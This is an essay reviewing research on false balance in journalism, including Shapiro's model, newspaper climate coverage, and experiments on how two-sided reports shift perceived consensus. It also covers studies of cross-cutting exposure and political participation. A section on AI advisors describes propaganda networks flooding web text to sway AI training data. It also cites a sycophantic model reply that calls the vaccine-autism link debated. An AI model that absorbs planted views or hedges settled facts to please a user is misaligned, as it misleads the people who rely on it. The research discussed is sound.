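Whether balanced reporting informs the voter depends on the price a party must pay an expert to advocate for it. An expert who speaks against the whole field loses professional standing, and the party has to compensate the expert for that loss. In Shapiro's notation, the price is c̄ when all the experts oppose the party, c̲/2 when they are evenly split (c̲ is smaller than c̄), and zero when they all agree with it. Shapiro measures these prices against the stakes, so a price of 1 equals what the party would gain if policy moved from its worst outcome to its best.

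Balance works well if c̄ is at least 1/2 and c̲ is at most 1/2. Parties then hire advocates when the experts are split, but find it too expensive when the experts all oppose them. For example, nobody pays a scientist to deny that a comet hit the sun. A two-sided report therefore shows the voter that the experts disagree, and a one-sided report shows that they agree. The voter learns the full distribution of expert opinion and has an expected loss of 0.025 at γ = 0.95, about half the loss from hearing a single random expert. Shapiro considers this the usual case.

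Balanced reports become uninformative if c̄ is below 1/2 and c̲ is below γ − 1/2. If neither party hires an advocate, a voter who reads one expert's opinion believes it with probability γ. When the experts are split, a party can pay for an advocate to bring the voter back to 50/50 whenever the journalist's randomly chosen expert opposes it. This is worth the money when c̲ is below γ − 1/2, so both parties do it.

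Once they do, an unchallenged opinion becomes even more convincing, because the voter infers that no advocate was available and that the experts must agree. A party facing a real consensus can now move the voter from certainty to 50/50, a gain of 1/2. If c̄ is below 1/2, the party will pay to do this too. Every report then has two sides whatever the experts think, so the voter learns nothing from it.

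To illustrate the effect of high stakes, suppose an advocate costs $1 million when all the experts oppose the party and $300,000 when the experts are split, and let γ = 0.95.

- If the policy is worth $1.5 million to each party, c̄ is 0.67 and c̲ is 0.4. Hiring against a consensus doesn't pay, and balance informs the voter.
- If it is worth $4 million, c̄ is 0.25 and c̲ is 0.15. Both are low enough for every report to show two sides.

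The likelihood of consensus matters too. If the stakes stay at $4 million but γ drops to 0.6, the limit on c̲ falls from 0.45 to 0.1, and c̲ is then too high to guarantee a collapse. An unchallenged expert leaves this voter only 60% convinced, so the parties have much less to gain by finding someone to disagree, and there is a stable outcome in which neither does. Shapiro draws a surprising conclusion from this: the public can end up knowing less about a question because science is good at answering it.

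The collapse also requires two competing parties. If only one party could hire an advocate, the voter could discount any reply from that side, and some information would always get through.

### How well the model fits

The history of climate coverage resembles the case in which balance fails. A leaked 1998 memo by a public relations representative of the American Petroleum Institute proposed to recruit and train five independent scientists for media work, and to measure success partly by the percentage of articles that raised questions about climate science. Ozone depletion was cheaper to fix because manufacturers already had substitutes for many uses of the chemicals responsible. Industry campaigned at first, but academic and government voices dominated the debate in the 1970s, and the United States banned non-essential uses of the chemicals before the decade ended.

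Shapiro also looked for signs that news about climate change failed to inform people. In a 2006 Pew survey of 1,500 Americans, 71% of daily newspaper readers and 68% of others saw solid evidence of warming, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a later Pew survey, 61% of daily readers and 43% of others knew which party controlled the House of Representatives, an uncontroversial fact. Newspapers evidently informed their readers about some subjects, but apparently not about warming.

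A comparison between countries suggests the same thing. In the early 1990s, 40% of American journalists and 21% of German ones defined objectivity as fairly expressing each side's position. Sceptical scientists later appeared in 24% of American newspaper articles on climate research and 2% of German ones. In 2010, 36% of Americans and 60% of Germans attributed rising temperatures to human activity. However, Shapiro had full figures for only three countries, and the United States and Germany differ in many other ways that could affect public opinion.

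Shapiro (2016) later revised the model and acknowledged that it overstates public ignorance. In the model, the voter never learns anything under a wide range of conditions, but Americans did eventually accept that smoking causes cancer. The model is therefore better read as an account of what slows learning.

### Balance as proof of impartiality

In the model so far, the journalist asks for a reply by assumption. Shapiro (2014) also explains why a journalist with no stake in the matter would ask for one even when the result tells the voter nothing. Suppose a few journalists secretly want to push the voter towards one answer, while the rest have no agenda and want the public to know it.

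An opinionated journalist reports a randomly chosen expert's opinion alone if it supports her view, and asks for a reply only if the expert disagrees with her. A one-sided report is therefore a sign of an agenda, and a journalist without an agenda can avoid suspicion by always presenting two sides.

Reporting one side or both can have a large effect on a journalist's reputation. Suppose one journalist in ten is opinionated, and both parties always have advocates. Opinionated journalists publish one-sided reports half the time and unopinionated journalists never do, so anyone who publishes a one-sided report must be opinionated. After a two-sided report, the chance that the writer is opinionated falls from 10% to about 5%. The unopinionated journalist gives up all the information in the report to get that improvement.

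Letting journalists report more information does not necessarily solve the problem. Shapiro considers a version where the journalist can also reveal which opinion came from the random expert and which from the party's advocate. An unopinionated journalist can still prefer the uninformative report, because an opinionated one would reveal the source whenever it helped her side.

The 2016 paper extends this to any choice of wording. Its example is a 1998 *Los Angeles Times* article on record warmth, whose subheading noted that some people remained sceptical. Writing that "some retired scientists" disputed the finding would have been accurate and more informative. But a newspaper with an environmentalist agenda would have written that too, so a reader might take it as a sign of bias.

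Doubt about who is right does not seem to fully explain why journalists present both sides. Shapiro points to a survey of climate journalists in five countries. Only 14% thought that climate sceptics had important alternative viewpoints, but more than a third thought that sceptics should receive equal treatment, so many evidently favoured balance without being in doubt themselves. This fits the reputational explanation, though some may have considered equal treatment a matter of fairness.

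In the model, the distortion shrinks when journalists are open about their political leanings. A journalist with a long record of voting Republican can report the consensus on climate change without anyone suspecting that an environmental group has captured her. The distortion disappears if journalists care only about seeming honest, and not about seeming neutral, because they then report the evidence as it stands.

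### An AI company accused of bias

Shapiro wrote about newspapers and broadcasters, so his model applies to AI only by analogy, with the developer in the journalist's place and the user in the voter's. A developer that sells one assistant to people of every political leaning has reason to fear a reputation for bias, especially now that the US government makes ideological neutrality a condition of its purchases. Any firm answer on a politicised subject could suggest an agenda, while a both-sides answer is safe. The company might then choose balance even when its own staff have no doubt about the evidence.

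An AI advisor has better sources than the journalist in Shapiro's model, who hears from one expert and one advocate. It can draw on surveys of researchers, systematic reviews and the statements of scientific bodies. It could therefore report the whole distribution of expert opinion, and a weight-of-evidence statement would be enough to do so. In the model, this cuts the expected loss at γ = 0.95 from 0.25 to 0.025.

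Being able to report the distribution doesn't give the company a reason to do it, as the example of the journalist who could reveal her source shows. But an AI company can answer the charge of a hidden agenda in a way the author of a single article can't, because its assistant answers questions on thousands of subjects, and the evidence will embarrass the left on some and the right on others. Shapiro notes that environmental groups campaigned to cast doubt on the safety of genetically modified food, although authoritative reviews had found no convincing evidence of harm to people. An assistant that reports the evidence as plainly on genetically modified food as on climate change will be harder to accuse of a hidden agenda.

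How informative an AI advisor's answers are may depend on what outsiders measure. Tests of political symmetry reward a company for seeming neutral, the motive that produces uninformative balance in Shapiro's model. Tests with known answers push the company towards honest reporting, which is the other case in the model.

Interested parties can also try to influence an AI advisor by planting material in its training data or in the web pages it retrieves. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a multilingual model filtered out Russian propaganda. It gives the example of a Russian network known as Pravda, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood AI training data than to reach human readers.

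Ordinary state media may have a similar effect without being aimed at AI. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up a substantial share of the web data in several less widely used languages, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* reports that models give answers more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is a correlation, but the researchers supported it with a case study of China showing that state-scripted news appears in training datasets. They concede in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that none of their studies proves the claim alone. This evidence concerns governments and politics. It makes it plausible that a company could blur a scientific consensus in the same way, but it doesn't show that any company has done so.

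Planting text online could be much cheaper than hiring an advocate. In Shapiro's model, scientists demand a high price to contradict their whole field because they have reputations to lose, and that price keeps balanced reporting informative. People who post anonymously don't face that risk. If an AI advisor treats whatever it finds online as a side worth presenting, c̄ falls towards zero and almost any interest group can afford to create a second side.

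The effect of a planted view depends on the assistant's instructions. If a thousand researchers all agree and a company pays one of them to dissent, an assistant told to present both sides will describe a debate, whereas one told to report how many experts hold each view will show agreement falling only from 100% to 99.9%. The second instruction protects users only if the assistant counts qualified researchers and independent studies. If it counts web pages instead, 3.6 million articles could make the planted view look like the majority view.

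## What false balance does to readers' beliefs

A both-sides answer on a settled question does the most harm if it leaves the reader thinking both sides are equally likely to be right. Psychologists have tested how much this kind of balance changes readers' beliefs, mostly with news articles, because journalists presented both sides long before AI developers asked their models to.

### How common false balance was in the news

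In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. They sampled 636 news stories, excluding opinion pieces, and found that 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming. Of these, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of the warming. Another 35% covered both views but stressed the human contribution, which came closest to what climate scientists were reporting. The rest were split about evenly between stories that stressed doubt and stories that mentioned only the human contribution.

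The benchmark was the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The share of balanced articles didn't differ significantly from what that benchmark called for in 1988 and 1989, but it did in every year from 1990 onwards.

*Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that the newspapers had a problem but points out a weakness in *Balance as bias*. Boykoff and Boykoff also counted how often journalists balanced calls for immediate, mandatory action against calls for caution, and they treated the first position as the scientific consensus. But what governments should do about warming is partly a question of values, and a journalist who reports two positions on it hasn't distorted the science. This criticism doesn't affect the 53% figure, which concerns only the cause of the warming.

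Balanced coverage later became much rarer. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) sampled 4,856 articles from 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published between 2005 and 2019. Of the 2,662 that took a view of what causes climate change, 90% presented people as the main cause, 150 (6%) balanced that view against natural causes, and 113 (4%) dismissed or minimised the human role. In the three American papers, the balanced share also works out at about 6%.

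The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because McAllister and colleagues studied a different set of newspapers and included letters and editorials, whose writers don't have to follow a newsroom's rules on balance. Still, a fall from 53% to 6% is too large for those differences to explain easily, and an earlier follow-up had already found American coverage moving towards the scientific consensus in 2005 and 2006. Even so, other researchers cited the 2004 paper 808 times between 2016 and 2021, often as evidence that the problem was continuing.

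The share of balanced articles varied by year and by newspaper. It rose to 10% in 2010, soon after hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and was 1% in 2015. Canada's *National Post* had one of the worst records, with only 71% of its articles in line with the science. False balance was the smaller part of its problem, since 9% of its articles gave balanced coverage of the human role and 20% dismissed it.

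Journalists can also favour a side by choosing what to cover. According to a 2020 study cited by McAllister and colleagues, three American newspapers gave press releases opposing climate action about twice as much coverage as those calling for it.

### What readers infer from two sides

*Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (Dixon and Clarke, 2013) tested how balanced coverage affects readers. It randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles: one with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one with only the claims against, one with only the claims for, and one about something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think medical experts were divided.

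Dixon and Clarke's statistical analysis suggests that the balanced article first led people to think that experts disagreed, and that this belief then made them less certain. That order is plausible but harder to establish than the effect itself, because the researchers controlled which article people read but not what they then believed about experts. Someone who has begun to doubt vaccines for another reason may also start to imagine that doctors have doubts.

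Climate experiments have found a similar effect on perceived agreement among scientists, with less sign of an effect on people's own views. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) compared people who read false-balance articles with a control group. The articles lowered readers' estimates of how much climate scientists agree, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The study found no significant effect on acceptance of human-caused warming, trust in scientists or support for climate policy.

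Some earlier results were mixed. In a 2004 experiment, readers became less certain when an article mentioned other studies with opposite results, but a quotation from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect. In a 2012 experiment, a pair of disagreeing articles made readers less certain about one scientific controversy and more certain about another.

All of these experiments are limited because the balanced and unbalanced articles differed in content and readers had nothing else to go on. A person who knows nothing about a field and reads that two of its experts disagree has some reason to think the field is divided, even though that conclusion is wrong in the case of vaccines.

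### Two comments against an exact count

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed every participant exactly how many experts held each view, so if two opposing comments still changed people's impressions, missing information couldn't be the reason.

In the first experiment, Americans recruited online estimated the scores of ten unnamed films from 2013 on Metacritic, a website that combines reviews into an overall score out of 100. Critics had largely agreed that five of the films were good and had disagreed about the other five, which were mediocre. One group of participants saw only how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received. Another group saw these counts and also read a line from the most positive review and a line from the most negative, knowing that these were the two extremes.

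Koehler then calculated how far apart each person placed the good films and the mediocre ones, adjusting for how much of the scale that person tended to use. In all three versions of the experiment, people who read the comments separated the two kinds of film less clearly. The table gives the effect size, *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The participant totals for the second and third versions include an extra group, described below.

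| Version | Participants analysed | Effect size (*d*) | Good films: counts only → with comments | Mediocre films: counts only → with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 184 | 0.29 | 90.0 → 88.4 | 54.6 → 54.1 |
| 1b | 275 | 0.35 | 89.6 → 87.1 | 56.4 → 54.3 |
| 1c | 281 | 0.59 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 53.8 → 53.5 |

If scores in each group follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.29 means that a random person from the counts-only group would separate the films better than one from the comments group about 58% of the time, and a *d* of 0.59 means about 66%. In the third version, participants had to rate each comment before estimating the film's score, so they couldn't skip the comments. Koehler suggests that balance might therefore matter more in ordinary reading, where quotations attract more attention than a statistic in the background.

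In points out of 100, however, the shifts were small. Even in the third version, the average for good films fell by only five points and stayed far above the midpoint. A film score isn't a probability, but if a reader's confidence in a claim that is 95% likely to be true fell by a similar amount, their Brier score would worsen very little compared with a fall to 50/50.

The comments changed people's general impressions more. At the end of the third version, Koehler asked people to rate how much the critics had agreed with one another across all ten films. The average rating was 3.6 among those who had seen only the counts and 2.5 among those who had seen the same counts and also read the comments.

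The film studies have weaknesses. The comments may have told participants something useful, since a count of negative reviews doesn't show how harsh the harshest one was. People's estimates of the true Metacritic score became significantly less accurate only in the first version. Koehler also excluded people who barely separated the good films from the mediocre ones, so he was using the outcome he was studying to decide whom to include.

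His second study avoids much of this. It used votes from a panel of leading American economists, who regularly vote on statements about policy and can add a comment. Each of 393 participants saw one of four statements with the percentages of economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. About half also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who didn't.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random economists gave the same answer |
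|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

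The chance in the last column is the sum of the squares of the three shares. Participants estimated this chance, rated how much the economists agreed, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would accept the statement. Koehler combined the three answers into one measure of perceived agreement.

The comments made little difference on automation and the minimum wage, where the economists were divided. On the carbon tax and taxi fares, the comments clearly lowered how much readers thought the economists agreed. People who had read them were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy on those two subjects. The order in which readers saw the percentages and the comments didn't affect how much agreement they perceived.

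Weak dissent was enough. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares conceded that higher prices at busy times were probably a good policy, but objected that some people would lose from it.

Of the three answers, only the prediction about 20 further economists showed no significant effect. Participants could get close to the right number by reading it off the table, and most may have done so. The comments had more influence on vaguer judgements, such as whether there was a lot of agreement or enough to act on. People usually judge expert opinion in these vaguer ways, because few ever have to predict a vote.

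### Why two comments might outweigh a count

One of four explanations Koehler considers is that people fail to allow for how the evidence they see was selected. In an older experiment, participants who saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard thought worse of prison guards in general, even when they knew the researchers had picked him because he was unusually cruel. A reader may likewise know that a dissenting economist speaks for 2% of the panel and still give the economist's comment too much weight.

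Another explanation is that two opposing comments lead readers to divide expert opinion into two categories, for and against. People tend to spread their estimates evenly across categories, so having two pulls their estimate of each side's share towards 50%. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

Disagreement could also make readers feel generally uncertain. People who hear both sides of a legal case make less confident predictions about it than people who hear one side, even when their predictions are more accurate. Some loss of confidence can therefore be healthy. It becomes a problem when readers have good reason to be confident, such as a vote of 93% to 2%.

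Finally, readers may feel that the two comments cancel out, but still give the count less weight because of them. Koehler thinks this dilution effect is the least likely explanation. In the second and third film experiments, he gave an extra group two typical comments that didn't conflict, and these blurred the distinction between good and mediocre films less than conflicting comments did. But that group's results fell between those of the other two groups and didn't differ significantly from either, so the case against dilution is weak.

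The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If readers overlook how the writer chose the comments, reminding them should help. If the two boxes are the cause, the writer could print comments in proportion to the number of experts on each side. If the feeling of conflict is the cause, it may help to point out that the writer created it by looking for people who disagree.

### Whether a weight-of-evidence statement repairs the damage

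The most encouraging evidence comes from three experiments on climate change in *When Fairness is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021). Contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when shown alongside a climate scientist's view, and whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. But estimates didn't drop among people who then read a statement about the broader consensus, and some of their beliefs and estimates moved closer to the science than before.

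This is compatible with Koehler's finding that participants who had better information were still affected, because the two studies made different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp showed that readers of a false debate are better off with a consensus statement than without one. Koehler gave everybody the count and showed that they were better off without the false debate. Both findings would hold if, to use invented numbers, readers put expert agreement at 60% after a debate alone, 85% after a debate and a statement, and 95% after a statement alone. An advisor that can state the weight of evidence should do so, and on a settled question it should also hesitate to quote the dissenter at length.

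The form of the statement matters too. In research that Koehler reviews, a vague remark that one expert belonged to a small minority didn't fully undo the effect of false balance. Giving a number did more to correct people's own beliefs about vaccines and autism when it came with a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority. For climate change, Rode and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment in which plain text, which a chatbot can easily provide, and a pie chart conveyed the consensus better than comparisons with other kinds of expert agreement. In another experiment, showing ten silhouettes of scientists, nine green and one red, had a positive but rather weak effect.

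Using the number of speakers to show the weight of evidence has worked less well. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments with 887 students in Germany. The students read about an invented disease and its vaccine, then watched a mock television debate about whether to get vaccinated. In some versions three advocates of the vaccine faced three deniers, and in others five advocates faced one denier.

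On average, every debate made students less willing to have the vaccination, and outnumbering the denier gave no reliable protection. Only one person on each side spoke in the first two experiments, but outnumbering the denier didn't help in the third either, where everyone spoke. About four in five students could recall exactly how many guests had been on each side, so most had noticed the imbalance. These results count against the idea that a proportional display is enough, although Schmid and colleagues measured attitudes and intentions and didn't ask about perceived consensus. Also, a panel with five out of six guests on one side shows only 83% agreement, well below the level on most settled questions.

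Warning students before the debate worked better. In the second and third experiments, some students first read a short explanation of false balance, which didn't reveal whether the coming programme was an example. The warning reduced the damage to intentions in both experiments, but only slightly, accounting for about 4% and 2% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. It protected general attitudes only in the second experiment. A direct reply to the denier's arguments had a larger effect, accounting for 8% and 13% of the variation in intentions.

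Cook and colleagues tested a similar idea in their climate experiment and got a different result. Explaining misleading techniques to people before they read a false-balance article had no significant effect on perceived consensus, whereas telling them about the consensus beforehand raised it substantially. The two findings are compatible because a warning gives people a reason to distrust a debate, which may protect their intentions, but doesn't tell them how many scientists agree.

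Consensus statements can also work when readers haven't seen a debate first. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015) told some of their 206 American participants that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe, and support for vaccines rose. But such gains are fragile. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes a reanalysis of an experiment in which 207 people saw either a consensus message about climate change or the same message followed by a fabricated petition, supposedly from thousands of dissenting scientists. The petition significantly lowered perceived consensus again.

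*Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) reports a panel experiment on climate coverage, in which 2,898 Americans completed the last of four surveys. Reading science coverage made people's beliefs more accurate, but the improvement faded between surveys, and sceptical opinion pieces reduced it further. Most of the other experiments measured beliefs within minutes, so they may overstate both the harm of one false debate and the benefit of one correction.

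### What the BBC changed

In 2011 the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, published a review of the BBC's science coverage that suggested some programmes had fallen into false balance. The BBC began holding workshops for reporters. According to PsyPost, trainers told staff, particularly those outside the news department, that impartiality means more than including a wide range of views, which can itself create false balance.

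In its 2014 conclusions, which Koehler quotes, the Trust asked journalists to try to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and to make that clear to audiences. The American broadcaster NPR had put a similar rule in its ethics handbook in 2012. Both follow weight-of-evidence reporting, in which journalists find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and report that along with the competing views, without having to decide for themselves what is true.

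Reporters used to need only two people who disagreed. Under this rule, they also have to find out how many others agree with each of them, which takes time and some familiarity with the field. Reporters often lack both, and presenting two sides used to spare them from checking. The rule also leaves the dissenter in the programme, and Koehler's results suggest that some distortion will remain even when the reporter gives the exact numbers.

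### From news articles to AI answers

A newspaper or television debate shows identifiable people disagreeing. An AI assistant usually summarises the disagreement in its own voice, so the dissenting view loses the force of a vivid quotation. If readers overreact to individual voices, the summary should distort their beliefs less. But it also makes the dissent harder to discount. A newspaper reader may learn that the dissenter is a retired engineer or works for a tobacco company, while a phrase like "some researchers" leaves out such details. That loss may be minor, since the contrarian's lack of expertise made no difference in Imundo and Rapp's experiments.

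An AI answer can create false balance without describing two sides. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, includes an example in which a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The faulty reply mentions research on timing and vaccine ingredients, calls the picture "complex and still debated", and asks what the user would like to know. The better reply states that the scientific consensus strongly rejects a link and that the original study was fraudulent, then offers to explain further. The study used such examples to check an automated grader, so they don't show how often assistants answer like this. Cheon found very little false balance in the answers of three small models, but didn't test what people believed after reading them.

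Partition dependence could affect readers of AI answers at least as much as newspaper readers. Assistants often arrange contested topics under headings such as "arguments for" and "arguments against", which divide the views into two categories for the reader. OpenAI's rule that each view should get space in proportion to its support would make the section for the better-supported view longer. The German debates suggest that this may not be enough, because viewers who knew that the advocates outnumbered the denier five to one were no better protected. Stating how many experts hold each view is probably safer than leaving readers to infer it from the length of the paragraphs.

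A both-sides answer often lacks a rebuttal as well. It may give the case against a vaccine in one paragraph and the case for it in another, without answering the specific claims against it. Schmid and colleagues found that a rebuttal protected viewers more than a warning did, and an assistant can easily put a rebuttal directly after each claim. Repeating a false claim still carries some risk. In experiments that USC Dornsife describes, climate sceptics' claims seemed truer when repeated, even though nearly all of the 172 participants accepted climate science.

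Readers also have to believe the assistant's account of the evidence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that an AI model was worse at correcting misconceptions when people had first heard that it was politically biased. A mild warning had about the same effect as a strong one. A weight-of-evidence statement may therefore do the least for people who already suspect the assistant of taking sides, who may also be the people who most need it on politicised science.

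Unlike a newspaper reader, the user of an assistant can ask a follow-up question. Asking how many scientists hold each view could get the missing information, and the assistant can repeat it whenever the subject comes up again, which should help the user remember it. Hearing both sides may also help someone who is trying to judge between them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two AI advisors argued opposite sides of factual claims about COVID-19, which helped human judges assess the claims without seeing the underlying sources. But those judges knew that each claim was in dispute and that their task was to decide whether it was true. A parent who asks an assistant about vaccines and reads that the matter is "still debated" may take that as the answer and see no reason to ask how many scientists are on each side.

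## Whether hearing opposing views reduces political participation

Political scientists have worried since the 1940s that people can understand both sides of a question and then do nothing about it. They mostly studied conversation rather than advice, asking whether people take less part in politics when their friends, relatives and colleagues disagree with them. They call contact with opposing political views cross-cutting exposure.

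Early election studies suggested that disagreement discourages political participation. In *The People's Choice* (1944), Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet reported that American voters under conflicting pressures, such as those from their social class and their associates, made up their minds later. *The American Voter* (1960) added that people with conflicting political feelings were somewhat less likely to vote.

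Researchers in this tradition usually inferred conflicting political pressures from the groups a person belonged to. They assumed, for instance, that a Catholic businessman heard Democratic views from other Catholics and Republican views from other businessmen. Later analysts found that the separate effects of each group membership were enough to explain the differences in turnout, and by the late 1970s most researchers had dropped the idea that conflict between groups reduced it. But the early studies hadn't recorded whether people talked politics with anyone who disagreed with them.

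### Asking people whom they talk to

The political scientist Mutz revived the question in *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* (2002), using two national telephone surveys of Americans to measure actual conversations.

In the weeks before the 1996 presidential election, 780 people each named up to three people they talked to about politics. They answered five questions about each discussion partner: how far their views differed, which party and which candidate the partner favoured, whether the partner shared their opinions on issues, and how often the two disagreed. Mutz combined the answers into a disagreement score for each partner and gave more weight to the scores of partners with whom the respondent discussed politics more often.

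The 1992 survey recorded more about what people did and less about their disagreements. Respondents named up to four people they discussed "important matters" with and one they had talked to most about the campaign, and reported which candidate each of them supported. These discussion partners also said whom they supported, and 78% of the respondents' reports were correct.

In both surveys, people who faced more disagreement from their partners took less part in politics. In 1992 they were less likely to report having voted for president or for Congress. They did less campaigning, such as putting up signs, giving money or persuading others. They also chose their presidential candidate later, which left them less time to campaign for anyone. In 1996 they were less likely to say they intended to vote.

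People who care little about politics might both participate less and not bother to seek out people who agree with them. Mutz therefore compared people with similar political interest and equally strong party loyalties. She also controlled for education, number of discussion partners, how often people talked politics and, in the 1996 survey, political knowledge. Disagreement was still linked to lower participation. Employment can't easily explain the link either, since working people encounter more disagreement but are also more active in politics.

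Political activity could still produce agreement rather than result from it, because someone who volunteers for a campaign will make friends who support the same candidate. Mutz considers this implausible for voting, because casting a ballot doesn't introduce anyone to new people. She is right about the act itself, but habitual voters may differ from other people in ways that the surveys didn't capture. She also tried to model how people come to have politically mixed networks. The results gave little reason to think that this explained the link with participation, but the model predicted networks too poorly to rule it out.

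### Mixed feelings and fear of an argument

Mutz proposed two reasons why disagreement might keep people out of politics. It might make them ambivalent, so that they no longer know which side to support. Or they might know what they think but stay quiet because taking sides would upset someone they care about, a pressure she calls social accountability.

To measure ambivalence, she used people's ratings of the two presidential candidates they liked best, on a scale with 5 as its neutral point. Her formula is

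ambivalence = average distance of the two ratings from 5 − difference between the two ratings.

A person who rates both candidates 9 feels strongly about each but prefers neither, so they score 4 − 0 = 4. An indifferent person who rates both 5 scores 0. A committed supporter who rates one candidate 9 and the other 1 scores 4 − 8 = −4. Measuring only the gap between the two ratings would not have distinguished the first two people.

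If ambivalence fully explained the link between disagreement and participation, the link should disappear among equally ambivalent people. Ambivalent people did participate less and decide later, but controlling for ambivalence usually weakened the link only slightly. It remained statistically significant for two of the four outcomes Mutz could test and fell just short of significance for the other two.

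Mutz then looked for signs of social pressure. Trying to persuade people or working for a candidate can mean facing someone who disagrees, while donating money or attending a rally usually doesn't. Disagreement had a stronger link with the confrontational activities, as she expected, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. The grouping was also rough, since she counted yard signs as non-confrontational even though neighbours who disagree can see them.

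The 1996 survey allowed a better test because it included four questions about people's reluctance to talk about politics, covering reasons such as disliking arguments, making enemies and worrying about what others would think. Mutz used the answers to divide people into those who avoided conflict more and less. Among those who avoided it more, disagreement was associated with a much lower intention to vote. Among the rest, the association almost disappeared when she also controlled for ambivalence.

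The two mechanisms together therefore accounted for the whole link, at least for the intention to vote, the only outcome for which Mutz had both measures. The scale for conflict avoidance was not very reliable, so one survey is not enough to establish this result. Mutz also cites a laboratory experiment by Green, Visser and Tetlock, in which people who had to answer to audiences with opposing views procrastinated, passed the decision to someone else or tried to leave the situation.

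Even the ambivalence seemed to have a social origin. Disagreement was associated with ambivalence mainly among people who avoided conflict. If learning good arguments for the other side made people ambivalent, it should also have affected those who didn't mind conflict. Mutz found no evidence that information from the other side was itself the cause. This matters a great deal for written advice, which presents opposing arguments without an opposing friend, but only experiments on people's decisions can show whether users of an AI advisor avoid the effect.

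It is odd that fear of other people's reactions should affect voting, which is secret. Mutz suggests that people expect colleagues to ask whether they voted, and then for whom. Someone who didn't vote doesn't have to choose between annoying the colleague and lying. This is plausible, but her surveys didn't test it.

### What people gain from disagreement

The same kind of conversation seems to make people more tolerant. Mutz (2002), in *Cross-Cutting Social Networks*, found that people with politically mixed networks were more aware of the legitimate reasons behind opposing views. They were also more politically tolerant, meaning more willing to uphold the civil liberties of groups they dislike. Her laboratory experiment, which varied whether people met agreeable or disagreeable political views, further supported the idea that exposure causes tolerance.

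Together, Mutz's two papers suggest a trade-off. Deliberation, in which citizens weigh opposing arguments, seems to need contact between people who disagree, while participation seems to thrive among people who agree and encourage one another. But enthusiastic participation isn't always a good sign. Mutz points to research on Weimar Germany, where Hitler drew support from highly active and uniform associations rather than from isolated individuals.

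She also distinguishes between reasons for staying out of politics. Few people would blame a citizen who studied both candidates and couldn't choose, and it would be perverse to push that citizen to campaign for one of them. Staying silent for fear of a friend's reaction is more troubling, because a democracy depends on people being able to disagree without losing their friendships.

The trade-off may extend to the news. Mutz cites the historian Michael Schudson's account of the early twentieth-century American press, in which openly partisan newspapers mobilised readers partly by keeping opposing views from them. By 2002 most American newspapers and broadcasters had no party allegiance. They exposed their audiences to far more opposing views than acquaintances did, but they no longer mobilised them politically.

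### Forty-eight studies and an average near zero

Other researchers often failed to find that disagreement reduces participation, and some found the reverse. *A meta-analysis of the effects of cross-cutting exposure on political participation* (Matthes, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) pooled 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants, some on conversation and others on the media. The average correlation between exposure to opposing views and participation was 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.05.

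If half of the people in a study encounter opposing views and half of all participants vote, a correlation of 0.002 means that turnout differs by a fifth of a percentage point between those who encounter opposing views and those who don't. The interval runs from four points lower to five points higher. This rules out a large average effect in either direction, though a turnout gap of three or four points could still decide a close election.

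Matthes and colleagues looked for conditions that might explain the null result. The topic, place and source of the disagreement made no difference, nor did the form of participation or the use of a survey rather than an experiment. The political scientist Arzheimer notes in *What we were reading*, an account of teaching the paper, that they also tested for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. Matthes and colleagues conclude that their results should ease fears about the effect of disagreement on political engagement.

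An average effect near zero can conceal opposite effects on different people, since disagreement may discourage some and energise others. Mutz found the reduction in participation among people who avoid conflict. In three surveys, Testa, Hibbing and Ritchie (2014) found that most people have both positive and negative feelings about conflict, and that these feelings strongly influence how disagreement affects their political behaviour. The meta-analysis gives good reason to doubt that disagreement reduces participation in general, but it provides much less evidence about people who avoid conflict.

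### What counts as disagreement

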